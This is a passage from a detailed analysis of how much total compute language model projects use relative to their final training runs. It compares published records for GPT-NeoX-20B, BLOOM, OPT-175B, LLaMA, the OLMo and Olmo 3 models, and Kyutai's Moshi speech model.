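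The 2024 study put the hardware cost of the whole GPT-3 project at $4 million, about a twelfth of Cottier's 2022 total. Its lower multiplier explains only a factor of about 1.5. Cottier's 2022 estimate also started from cloud rental prices and applied discounts, while the 2024 study counted only the value that the hardware lost while the project used it. Rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average in the 2024 study, so the two differences together don't explain the whole gap. Because the total is the price of the final run times the multiplier, an error in that price changes the total by the same proportion.

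Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the four models, if pay includes company shares. Hardware and energy made up the rest. Dividing the full cost, including staff, by the compute cost of the final run would give a ratio between about 3 and 4.5, even though the assumed K was only 2.2.

One estimate for GPT-4 is much higher because it compares two different kinds of cost. *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the model's total cost at half a billion dollars, based mainly on public information about spending and investment. Renting the hardware for the final run on a long contract would have cost about $60 million, so the ratio is about 8. But the total is meant to reflect the investment needed to produce a frontier model, which includes more than the compute one project uses.

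One reader took the ratio to be about 7 and objected that spending 86% of compute on testing was hard to believe, though two or three times the final run seemed possible. It was reasonable to object to treating the figure as K, but the reader's sense that 86% was too high was less reliable. Morrison and colleagues later measured a development share of 82.2% for Olmo 3.

### How much one expert's opinion can show

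An industry researcher in 2022 could have seen internal budgets that outsiders couldn't, so even one opinion was useful. But the estimate came without a list of runs or a definition of what counted as part of the project. It isn't clear whether the researcher meant GPU-hours or FLOP, or whether "preliminary work" included experiments shared with other models.

Rethink Priorities describes a roughly 500-hour project in which Cottier consulted some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He cited only one of the experts for the multiplier. He also warned that he had low confidence in many of his estimates and that some were not based on much. His 90% interval describes how sure he felt, not the spread of a sample of projects, so there is no reason to expect nine out of ten projects to fall inside it.

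The interval also allows for less variation than the researcher did. If K follows the log-normal distribution used above, the chance that it exceeds 10 is less than one in 50,000, yet the researcher wouldn't have been shocked by a figure that high for a beginner. The two are consistent only because Cottier was estimating K for established labs, so a group planning its first large model can't use 5 as a safe upper limit.

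He also did most of the research between April and August 2022, when the models he studied each came mainly from one long pretraining run. His estimate does not separately account for the many rounds of post-training that developers now do.

### Which later measurements fit

Measurements of pretraining fit the estimate fairly well. BLOOM's 2.7 is inside the interval of 2 to 5, and OPT-175B's 2 is at its lower edge. Cottier hadn't used either figure in 2022, so they are a fair test of his estimate, but not of the 2024 multiplier, which was partly based on them. The earlier OLMo models had a K of about 2, also at the lower edge. Olmo 3's pretraining alone had a K of 3.2, almost exactly the middle of his interval on a logarithmic scale.

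For Olmo 3 as a whole, K was 5.6, above both intervals. Assuming the same log-normal distribution, a value that high had about a 2% chance under Cottier's 2022 estimate and about a 0.5% chance under the 2024 multiplier. The post-training stages each had a K above 11, much further above the intervals. Morrison and colleagues expect the development share to keep rising as training pipelines become more complex, so a multiplier based on pretraining is likely to underestimate total compute by more for newer models.

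Every part of Moshi that López-Rauhut and colleagues measured separately falls outside the range. The final run's share was largest for the text model, at 15.5%, so K was about 6.5 or more for every part.

Company figures are on both sides of the upper limit. Denain and Wu estimated final shares of 10% to 23% for three companies, which correspond to ratios of about 4.3 to 10. However, company ratios don't directly test an estimate for one language model. The ratio Epoch AI calculated for OpenAI, for example, includes a video model, Sora Turbo.

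## Records from the first open replications, 2022–23

OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the model private. Over the next three years, several groups built open models of the same kind, and some published how long their machines had run. At the time, developers used nearly all of a final run's compute for pretraining, so the fairest recent figure to compare with these records is the K of 3.2 for Olmo 3's pretraining.

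### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, trained the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100 processors from the cloud company CoreWeave. Black, Biderman and colleagues (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022) tracked the project's energy use because they doubted that a widely quoted estimate of emissions from language research was typical. The final run took 1,830 hours, and "scaling, testing, and evaluation" took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the same machines. The whole project therefore used 1.5 times as much compute as the final run (K = 1.5). The ratio for energy is the same, since the project used 66.24 megawatt-hours and the final run used 43.92 of them.

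The final run's 1,830 hours are about what one uninterrupted run should take. Training the model on roughly 470 billion tokens requires 5.7 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula, or about 7.6 × 10²² including the intermediate results that the software recalculated to save memory. If the reported speed of 117 trillion operations a second per GPU counts the recalculation, this would take about 1,870 hours, so the 1,830 hours can include almost no repeated work.

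Black and colleagues kept testing to a minimum. A full-size hyperparameter search was infeasible, so they chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had used for its 13- and 175-billion-parameter models and copied the larger model's batch size. They did not remove duplicates from their training text, partly because they lacked the resources for large-scale ablations. The architecture was almost identical to that of GPT-J, an earlier 6-billion-parameter model.

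The developers thought their settings were almost certainly not the best. They also found a coding error that gave each layer two separate normalisation steps instead of a shared one, but training was too far along to restart. Small experiments later suggested that the error did no harm. If it had forced them to restart halfway through, K would have been 2.0.

Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told Cottier that this ratio was exceptional. Biderman explained that the team had already gained a lot of experience from smaller, similar models such as GPT-J, and "probably got a bit lucky" in training the large one successfully after so little testing. The 920 hours exclude the compute for those earlier models. If GPT-J was trained on a similar amount of text, counting its training as development would raise K by about 0.3, to 1.8.

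EleutherAI's later work supports the point about luck. *Pythia* (2023) describes a suite of models in eight sizes, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Training one model of each size took 136,070 A100-hours. The researchers trained the suite on two versions of the same dataset and then had to train both suites again, for a total of 544,280 A100-hours. If the first attempts count as development, K is 2.0 without any small tests. The hours were calculated by multiplying the time per training step by the number of steps and GPUs, so they leave out crashes and waiting, which would raise K.

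### BLOOM

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages. BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The workshop's architecture group published its experiments in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The million hours in the title were the budget for the final run only, for which the workshop had 384 GPUs for 18 weeks, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours. The run used 1,082,990 of them, according to *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023).

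The K of 2.7 for BLOOM is a ratio of emissions. *BLOOM* (2022), the workshop's main paper on the model, attributes about 37% of total emissions to the final run and the rest to intermediate training runs, evaluation and other processes. The ratio covers only the workshop's computing on Jean Zay, so any experiments its members ran elsewhere would raise it.

A share of emissions can stand in for a share of GPU-hours here because all the work used the same electricity supply. Luccioni and colleagues calculated the final run's energy by multiplying its GPU-hours by the chip's maximum power of 400 watts. If they calculated the experiments' energy the same way, the two shares differ only where an experiment used a different type of chip.

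The ratio is meaningful only if both sides count the same kinds of emissions. Luccioni and colleagues put the final run at 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent counting only the energy for running the GPUs, and at 50.5 tonnes when they included manufacturing the equipment and the power that servers and cooling use regardless of the workload. The 37% seems to rest on the lower figure, which implies a total of about 67 tonnes. Dividing 67 by 50.5 would give a K of 1.3, but that would mix the two measures.

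The architecture group's experiments can be added up separately. Its members mostly trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens, a size they chose as a compromise between cost and the chance that the results would hold for a model a hundred times larger. They compared three datasets, several ways of representing word order, two activation functions (the simple non-linear steps inside each layer), an extra normalisation step, and English-only against multilingual text. Their results tables imply about nine distinct runs, two of them extended to 300 billion tokens. The usual formula gives the following approximate amounts:

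| Work | FLOP | Share of planned final run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine runs with 1.3 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²² | 3% |
| One engineering test with 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 6% |
| Largest of the multilingual scaling-law models, 6 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²² | 3% |
| Planned final run | 3.9 × 10²³ | 100% |

These runs come to about 12% of the final run, which would make K only 1.12. The emissions figure implies that development used 170% of the final run's energy. Even if the experiments in the table used their chips half as efficiently as the final run, they would account for only about a seventh of that development energy. The rest must be work that Le Scao and colleagues had no reason to describe in a paper about architecture, such as other intermediate models, evaluation, debugging and tests of the training software. So when a company releases no totals, an outsider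 who adds up the experiments in a published paper can miss most of the development compute.

Some work that added little to the FLOP count was valuable. The group timed 20 possible shapes for the final model on the actual hardware. The one it chose ran 3% faster than a close alternative, which saved around 30,000 GPU-hours over the run.

### OPT-175B and its logbook

Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B on 992 A100s. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) estimated in *OPT*, from the difference between those two counts, that the system had also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

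Training also diverged repeatedly. When it did, the engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. At one point they switched to a different optimisation method, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

The logbook is useful for planning a large run, but it isn't an account of compute. Converting a restart into GPU-hours requires knowing how long the machines were idle and how many steps the engineers had to repeat. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) used the logs in *LLaMA* to estimate that the run took 34 days, or 809,472 GPU-hours. If there were 105 restarts and each took one hour from every GPU, the loss would be 13% of that total. At four hours each, it would be 51%. The logbook also covers only the main run, so it doesn't show how much compute went to earlier experiments or to those on other machines.

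The only figure for OPT's total is in a footnote to its carbon estimate, and it covers ablations, baselines and downtime. Cottier and colleagues read the footnote's "roughly 2× higher" as a K of 2, but it could also mean higher by twice the original amount, which would make K 3. *BLOOM* seems to use the second reading, because it describes its own development share of 63% as slightly less than OPT's. OPT's share would be 67% if K is 3, but only 50% if K is 2.

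A rough calculation also supports a K of 3. The baselines are presumably the smaller OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and total 120 billion. If each was trained on 300 billion tokens, as the learning-rate schedule suggests, together they took 69% as much compute as the largest model. Keeping 992 GPUs for two months, including downtime, takes about 1.4 million GPU-hours, nearly 1.8 times the estimate for the run. Baselines and downtime would then bring K to about 2.4 before any ablations. However, the footnote concerns emissions, and idle GPUs use less power than busy ones. Zhang and colleagues also don't say which baselines they included, so a K of 2 remains possible.

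Meta released the smaller models too. If their training counts as part of the final runs, K falls to about 1.2 on the first reading of the footnote and 1.8 on the second.

### LLaMA

Meta's next open models, released in 2023, came in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues did not list their experiments, but they estimated that developing the models had taken 2,048 A100s for approximately five months. They also gave the GPU-hours for each released model:

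| Model | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 1,022,362 |
| All four | 1,770,394 |

Five full months on 2,048 GPUs is about 7.5 million GPU-hours, which makes K 4.2. The energy estimate in the same paper implies a lower K. Touvron and colleagues calculated energy as GPU-hours times 400 watts, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads, and got 2,638 megawatt-hours for the whole project. That corresponds to 6.0 million GPU-hours, or four months of the cluster's time, which makes K 3.4. They don't explain the one-month difference, but they may have rounded up the duration or allowed for time when the GPUs were not running.

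Both values of K fall within Cottier's interval of 2 to 5. Dividing by the largest model alone takes them outside it:

| | Five full months | Stated energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total GPU-hours | 7.5 million | 6.0 million |
| K, all four models | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| K, 65B model alone | 7.3 | 5.9 |

The ratio for all four models describes the project better, because Touvron and colleagues trained the smaller ones for users who needed something cheaper to run. In the second ratio, they count as preparation for the 65-billion-parameter model. Someone who wanted to build only the largest model would not train the other three to completion, but might need most of the same experiments. Removing the three smaller runs from the total gives a K of 5.1 to 6.6 for that case.

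The final-run figure in the ratio also appears to assume no interruptions, whereas the total is based on calendar time. At the reported speed of 380 tokens per second per GPU, training the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens would take almost exactly the GPU-hours in the table. Any time lost to crashes during the final runs would therefore count as development. Training the four models one after another at full speed would have occupied the cluster for 36 days. The other three or four months could have gone to ablations, failed runs, repairs or idle time, in any proportion.

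### Comparing the records

| Project | Unit | Boundary | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Machine hours | Testing and evaluation for this model, without GPT-J | 1.5 |
| Pythia | Calculated GPU-hours | Two suites, each trained twice, with no other experiments | 2.0 |
| OPT-175B | Estimated emissions | Ablations, baselines and downtime, against the largest model | 2 or 3 |
| BLOOM | Emissions | All the workshop's computing on Jean Zay, against the largest model | 2.7 |
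| LLaMA, all four models | GPU-hours from duration or energy | Five months of a cluster, against all released models | 3.4–4.2 |
| LLaMA-65B alone | GPU-hours from duration or energy | The same five months, against the largest model | 5.9–7.3 |

The figures for OPT-175B and BLOOM are comparable to the one for LLaMA-65B, because all three count the smaller models in the family as development. OPT's figure for the whole family, 1.2 or 1.8, is comparable to LLaMA's 3.4 to 4.2. Averaging these figures or using them to rank how efficiently the teams worked would be a mistake.

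LLaMA's five months also include idle time, which Pythia's hours exclude. If the LLaMA cluster stood idle for a quarter of the time outside the final runs, counting only busy GPU-hours would give a K of 3.4 instead of 4.2.

The totals for GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM include evaluation, which for GPT-NeoX-20B covers tests of the finished model, but Pythia's training hours exclude it. Only Black and colleagues say they tracked their energy use throughout development. The total for OPT is a one-line estimate, and the total for LLaMA is based on an approximate figure.

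All these boundaries exclude earlier work that the teams built on. GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM took most of their hyperparameters from GPT-3, and LLaMA's developers drew on the Chinchilla study when deciding how much text to train on. The ratios therefore describe projects that adapted published methods.

The difference between GPT-NeoX-20B and LLaMA is too large for idle time alone to explain. Even with the lower total and all four models in the denominator, K would fall to 1.5 only if the LLaMA cluster had been idle for about four fifths of the time outside the final runs.

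## Measured accounts of the OLMo models

The totals for OPT-175B and LLaMA come from a footnote and an approximate duration. Ai2 kept better records for its OLMo models, measuring the GPU-hours and power use of both development and final runs, first for a series of models up to OLMo 2 and then for Olmo 3. Its researchers wanted to estimate environmental impact, but K can be calculated from the same measurements.

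### The models up to OLMo 2

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* covers a series of models ranging from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. Ai2 trained each on 1.7 to 5.6 trillion tokens. During each run, the researchers logged the power draw of one machine's GPUs more than once a second and multiplied it by the number of machines. They defined development as the runs used to make training more stable, test starting values for the parameters, explore mid-training recipes, and choose the hyperparameters and data mixtures.

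| Model size | Development runs | Development GPU-hours | Development energy (MWh) | Final-run energy (MWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 billion | 20 | 29,000 | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 227 | 164,000 | 109 | 30 |
| 7 billion | 375 | 269,000 | 196 | 582 |
| 13 billion | 156 | 191,000 | 116 | 230 |
| Mixture of experts | 35 | 27,000 | 19 | 54 |
| Total | 813 | 680,000 | 459 | 913 |

(The development figures for the 1-billion-parameter group are what remains of the totals after subtracting the other groups. A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 1 billion out of 7 billion.)

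The average development run took about 840 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on one eight-GPU machine. Calculating K separately for each model size would be misleading because small runs are often used to develop larger models. The separate values would be 4.6 for the 1-billion-parameter group and 1.3 for the 7-billion-parameter group.

For the whole series, K (total use divided by use in the final runs) is (459 + 913) / 913, or 1.5, when measured by energy. The researchers used 1.65 million GPU-hours in total, of which 0.97 million went to the final runs, so K is 1.7 when measured by GPU-hours.

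These two figures don't seem to cover the same runs. Dividing 913 MWh by 0.97 million GPU-hours gives 941 watts per GPU, but an H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the 20% the researchers allow for cooling and other overheads. The mismatch probably comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 trained on LUMI, a European supercomputer. The energy total includes the 149 MWh used to train it, but the 1.65 million GPU-hours appear to exclude it. Without that model, the average falls to a plausible 788 watts, and K by energy rises to 1.6.

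The final runs also include six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released, which used 84 MWh in total. Under the definitions used here, those are development runs. Reclassifying them raises K measured by energy from 1.50 to 1.66. Measured in GPU-hours, K would be about 1.9, assuming the six models drew the same average power as the other final runs.

### Olmo 3 by training stage

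The final runs of Olmo 3 took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, for a K of 5.6. Compared with the earlier series, the final runs used about 50% more GPU-hours, while development used ten times as many. An appendix to Morrison and colleagues' paper divides both by stage. The last two columns below convert the figures to K and show how much each stage's development adds to K for the whole project:

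| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | K for the stage | Added to project K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | 3.2 | 1.88 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% | 40 | 1.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | 14 | 0.19 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | 35 | 0.04 |
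| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% | 14 | 0.31 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% | 11 | 0.56 |
| All stages | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% | 5.6 | 4.61 |

A stage can have a very high K and hardly affect the project. Development for preference optimisation took 34 times as much compute as the final runs of that stage, but those runs were so short that skipping all the experiments would have lowered the project's K by only 0.04. The project's K is a weighted average of the stages' values:

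K for the project = sum over all stages of (stage's share of final compute × K for the stage)

Pretraining has 86.5% of the final compute, so its K of 3.2 counts for far more than the others.

Among the short stages, only mid-training used a large amount of compute for development in absolute terms. The final mid-training run of the 7-billion-parameter model took 4,848 GPU-hours, and development in this row of the table used about 500 times as much. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used mid-training to improve the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Researchers first tested individual data sources in quick experiments. They then combined the promising ones into candidate mixtures and evaluated both the resulting base model and how well it responded to post-training.

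Post-training, by contrast, had a modest effect on K. Pretraining and mid-training together had a K of 4.9, and adding all of post-training raised it to 5.6. Most of the increase from 3.2 for pretraining to 5.6 for the full project therefore came from mid-training. (The mid-training row also includes the stage that teaches the model to handle long documents, which is why its final runs total 62,183 GPU-hours.)

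The pretraining K of 3.2 may be too low, because Morrison and colleagues group mid-training with "data mixing", and some of those experiments may have helped choose the pretraining data. If all of them did, K for pretraining would be about 5. The combined figure of 4.9 doesn't depend on how the experiments are split between the two stages, so it is safer for comparing Olmo 3 with older models.

### Which runs count as final

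In post-training, tuning runs may differ from the final run in only a few settings. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then merged two of the resulting models by combining their parameters. Morrison and colleagues count the two runs whose models were merged as final, at about 9,000 GPU-hours each, and the other two as development. If all four counted as final, K for supervised fine-tuning would fall from 14 to about 7.5, but K for the project would fall only from 5.6 to 5.5.

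The list of final runs also omits seven "RL-Zero" models that Ai2 released. Ai2 made them by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model so that researchers could study the effect of its training data. Counting them as final runs would lower K to 5.4 if each took as much compute as reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and the project total already includes them.

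Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The 56 days include crashes, repeated evaluations and learning-rate sweeps, but not the 7-billion-parameter models, a later extension of reinforcement learning, or the experiments that produced the recipe. The team developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one. At the same price, all 8.3 million GPU-hours used for Olmo 3 would cost $16.7 million, about six times as much.

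K is less certain in FLOP than in GPU-hours. The gap between development and final training would be smaller in FLOP, because experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final runs and so perform fewer operations per GPU-hour. Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in utilisation but conclude that the gap would be even larger. Ettinger and colleagues report a utilisation of 41% to 43% for pretraining. If the final runs as a whole achieved twice the utilisation of the experiments, K would be 3.3 in FLOP.

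The power measurements suggest a smaller difference, since development used only about 8% less energy per GPU-hour than the final runs. But power is an imperfect guide to useful computation. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generated answers drew about 600 watts, close to the 620 to 649 watts of pretraining, even though generation uses the chip less efficiently. The GPUs that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent most of their time waiting.

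### Synthetic data

The 8.3 million GPU-hours exclude the 4.9 million hours on AMD MI250X processors that Ai2 used to generate synthetic data on the Frontier supercomputer. MI250X hours aren't comparable with H100 hours, but Morrison and colleagues add the two in their summary table, for a total of 13.2 million. Treating them as equal would give a K of 8.9 if generating the data counts as development and 2.1 if it counts as part of the final run.

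An MI250X contains two processing units, and the researchers count each as a separate GPU. Counting whole chips would halve the total to about 2.4 million hours without changing the amount of work. Each unit draws about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100. If an hour on one unit counts as a third of an H100-hour, data generation took the equivalent of 1.6 million H100-hours. K would then be 6.7 if data generation counts as development and 3.2 if it counts as part of the final run, close to the figures from emissions. But this conversion accounts only for electricity, and two chips using the same amount of electricity can produce different amounts of text.

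Even with better conversion rates, it would be unclear how much of the synthetic data work to count as development and how much as part of the final run. Ai2 used the generated text for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and also ran models on the reinforcement learning prompts to remove those that were too easy. Generating text that ended up in the released model's training data arguably counts towards the final run, while generating text for a rejected mixture is development. Morrison and colleagues give only one total for the two, so K without synthetic data, 5.6, is the best figure to compare with other projects.

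### The earlier share was not 50%

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* reports that developing the earlier OLMo models had about 50% of the impact of training them, not 50% of the total. Morrison and colleagues treat the figure as a share of the total when they compare it with the 82.2% development share for Olmo 3. They also describe development of the earlier models as using roughly as many resources as the final runs, which would make the earlier K about 2. The energy figures confirm the 50%-of-training result, since the 459 MWh used for development is half of the 913 MWh used for training but a third of the combined 1,372 MWh.

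The increase was therefore larger than Morrison and colleagues report:

| Measure | Earlier models | Olmo 3 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development share of GPU-hours | 41% | 82.2% | 2.0 times |
| Development share of energy | 33% | 80.9% | 2.4 times |
| Development per unit of final training, GPU-hours | 0.70 | 4.6 | 6.6 times |
| Development per unit of final training, energy | 0.50 | 4.2 | 8.4 times |

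They put the increase in the share at roughly 65%, but the share at least doubled. The correction also places the earlier OLMo models, with a K of 1.5 to 1.7, below Cottier's 2022 estimate of 2 to 5 rather than at its lower edge.

Counting the six unreleased models as development would raise the earlier development share to about 48% of GPU-hours, close to 50%. Morrison and colleagues don't mention counting them this way, and their description matches the wording of the original result closely enough that a simple mistake seems more likely.

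### How much of the increase is due to counting

Some of the increase may still come from differences between the two sets of records. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that figures for the resources used by AI systems aren't comparable unless they describe the same product and use the same boundary for what is counted. They cite estimates of language models' water use that differed by orders of magnitude, partly because only some included the water used to generate electricity. Three of the paper's five authors had worked on the earlier OLMo measurements.

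The earlier OLMo account covers several generations of models, including four released 7-billion-parameter models, and adds all their final runs together, while the Olmo 3 account covers a single generation. The earlier account also counts some unreleased models as final, while the later one leaves out the released RL-Zero models. Both differences make the increase in K from the earlier account to the later one look larger.

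If all 459 MWh of development and the 84 MWh for unreleased models had served only OLMo 2's two models, which used 387 MWh, K for OLMo 2 would be 2.4. This extreme assumption almost certainly overstates K, because the experiments also served other models, including the mixture of experts. Even so, 2.4 is less than half of Olmo 3's K by energy, 5.2, so differences in counting can explain part of the increase, but not most of it.

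The emissions totals also exaggerate how much the whole project grew. Morrison and colleagues report about eight times the emissions of the earlier series, while total GPU-hours rose about fivefold. The later emissions figure includes synthetic data and the electricity used by other parts of the servers, which the earlier one left out. Counting that electricity raises the development and final-run figures by the same proportion, so it does not affect K.

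### Do more stages explain the rest?

Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to a longer training process. In their view, a pipeline with only pretraining has one major tuning cycle, while Olmo 3's has at least six, because each stage has its own data choices and hyperparameters.

This is part of the explanation, since development in the post-training stages took 1.6 million GPU-hours, more than all the final runs combined. But adding stages with the same K as pretraining would leave the weighted average unchanged. The overall K rises only when the ratio of experimental compute to final-run compute is higher in the new stages than in the old ones.

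The stage figures also show a large increase in work that Ai2 was already doing. The earlier development runs included experiments with mid-training recipes, so the closest match in Olmo 3 is pretraining and mid-training combined. K for that part rose from 1.7 to 4.9 in GPU-hours, which accounts for about four fifths of the increase to 5.6. Post-training accounts for the rest. Some of the four fifths comes from the long-document stage, which was new in Olmo 3, but the data don't show how much. Even for pretraining alone, K rose from at most about 1.9 to 3.2.

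A larger compute budget may explain more than the added stages do. Olmo 3's development GPU-hours would take about nine months on the 1,024-GPU cluster that Ai2 dedicated to it, while those of the earlier series would take four weeks. With that much capacity, a team can test many more data mixtures whether or not it adds a stage. Morrison and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that development costs grow with ambition. López-Rauhut and colleagues put more weight on how new each component is. The Olmo 3 figures can't separate these explanations because the budget, the number of stages and the amount of new work all grew together.

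Predictions of K depend on which explanation is chosen. Morrison and colleagues expect K to keep rising as developers add stages, and cite estimates based on company spending to support a high development share. But the final run can grow too. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Extending a run whose settings already work takes little additional tuning. If the final reinforcement learning runs had used ten times as much compute and development had stayed the same, K would have been 3.7 instead of 5.6, even though the project would have used more compute.

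## How novelty changes the ratio: the Moshi speech model and its text model

Kyutai's Moshi team built a conventional text model and an unusual speech model in one project. This makes its logs more useful for studying how much novelty by itself raises K, which the Olmo 3 records can't show. López-Rauhut and colleagues analysed 3,534 logged runs and divided the project's compute among four modules.

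Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) describe in *Moshi* how the modules fit together. Helium, the text model, is a standard transformer with refinements that other developers had already tested. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. Mimi, the tokenizer, turns speech into tokens that a language model can predict, and turns predicted tokens back into speech. The main model starts from Helium's parameters and learns to predict Mimi's tokens. Kyutai used a variant of the main model, the data generator, to produce artificial conversations for training. The model's online documentation, *moshika pytorch bf16* (2024), lists 20,000 hours of these conversations.

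Most voice assistants at the time used separate programs to recognise speech, write a reply and read it aloud. Moshi processes speech directly and listens while it talks, so it has to model two streams of sound at once. A second of speech takes three or four tokens as text, but Mimi produces 100, which is too many for a large model to generate one by one in a live conversation. Défossez and colleagues therefore combined a large network that takes 12.5 steps a second with a small one that fills in the tokens for each step. They found that speech was more stable if the model predicted the finer details of the sound one or two steps late, and that its language improved if it first predicted the text of what it was about to say. Kyutai had to run experiments to make these design choices, whereas developers of text models could find tested answers to many of their design questions in earlier papers.

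### Where the compute went

The project took 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 372 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one processor running for a year). Kyutai's cluster of 1,016 H100s would take about 134 days to do that much work, and about five days to do the final runs alone.

| Type of run | Share of compute | GPU-years | Added to K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and tuning | 71% | 264 | 18.7 |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% | 41 | 2.9 |
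| Failed runs | 10% | 37 | 2.6 |
| Debugging | 3.9% | 15 | 1.0 |
| Final runs | 3.8% | 14 | 1.0 |

López-Rauhut and colleagues report only that the final runs used less than 4% of the project's compute, but their other figures allow a closer estimate. Helium used 14% of the project's compute, and its final run used 15.5% of that, or 2.2% of the total. That run made up 57% of the compute for all final runs, so together they used about 3.8% of the total, which gives a K of about 26.

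Failures and bugs explain little of this. Debugging used about as much compute as all the final runs, but design and tuning used almost 19 times as much. Without any failed runs, debugging or ablations, K would still have been about 20.

### Comparing the modules

López-Rauhut and colleagues also give the final share for each module and training phase:

| Module | Phase | Final share | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
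| Helium | All training | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Main model | Pretraining | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main model | Post-training | 0.9% | 110 |
| Main model | Fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
| Data generator | Post-training | 10.6% | 9 |
| Data generator | Fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Mimi | All training | 0.9% | 110 |

K is about 40 for the main model as a whole, higher than the 26 for pretraining, its largest phase, because the whole-model figure includes early experiments that don't belong to any one phase. The main model used 60% of the project's compute. Pretraining took 35 percentage points of that, and most of the other 25 went to experiments that Kyutai ran while it was still working out the design. The final pretraining run used 3.9% of the 35 points, or 1.37% of the project's compute. Dividing 35 by 1.37 gives 26, while dividing 60 by 1.37 gives 44. Adding the main model's final post-training and fine-tuning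 runs to the denominator lowers its K to between 37 and 44.

Novelty explains only part of the difference between Helium's K of 6.5 and the main model's 40. Developing the main model took about five times as much compute as developing Helium, but its final runs took only about two thirds as much as Helium's, partly because it started from Helium's parameters and didn't have to learn language from scratch. If Helium's training counts as the first stage of the main model's, the two together used 74% of the project's compute and had a K of about 20.

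Mimi's K of about 110 is also hard to attribute to novelty alone. Its developers started from existing audio codecs, which are programs that compress sound, and added several new features. The main model departed further from earlier designs but had a far lower K. Mimi's final run was short, which can make K very high, as in Olmo 3's preference optimisation.

The data generator is a better comparison because it has almost the same design as the main model. Kyutai had already designed and trained the main model, and changed the post-training and fine-tuning only slightly for the generator. K fell from about 110 to 9 for post-training and from 50 to 12 for fine-tuning. The architecture was just as unusual, but the team now knew how to train it. So K seems to depend more on how much a team still has to find out than on how unusual the design is. The compute Kyutai used to learn this counts towards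 the main model, so a lab starting without that knowledge should not expect a K as low as the generator's.

### A few large runs used most of the compute

Early in the project, Kyutai ran many short jobs on a few GPUs. Later, a few long pretraining runs used most of the compute. Excluding Helium, for which Kyutai supplied only totals, 42% of the runs took less than one GPU-day each and added almost nothing to the total. The largest 13%, which each took more than about one GPU-month, used 89% of the compute.

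Nineteen runs took more than three GPU-years each, and together they used 30% of the compute. They averaged about five GPU-years, about as much as the main model's final pretraining run. Runs of more than five GPU-years used 43% of the main model's pretraining compute, or about 56 GPU-years, so there were at most 11 of them. Kyutai therefore probably did several pretraining runs about as large as the one that produced the released model.

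The 1,472 failed runs were much smaller. They made up 42% of all logged runs but averaged only about 220 GPU-hours, because the team usually stopped them quickly. Only four took more than a GPU-year. The 80 ablation runs averaged about 4,500 GPU-hours, and 13 took more than a GPU-year.

On other clusters, too, a small share of jobs takes most of the GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of logs from Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023. About 40% of jobs failed, and most errors occurred soon after a job started. On one of the lab's two clusters, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time, while evaluation accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. The 94% covers all pretraining jobs on the cluster, whether or not they produced a released model, so it is not a final share. On the cluster described in *SAKURAONE*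 (2026), jobs that used at least 17 machines made up 3.3% of the total and took 73.3% of GPU time.

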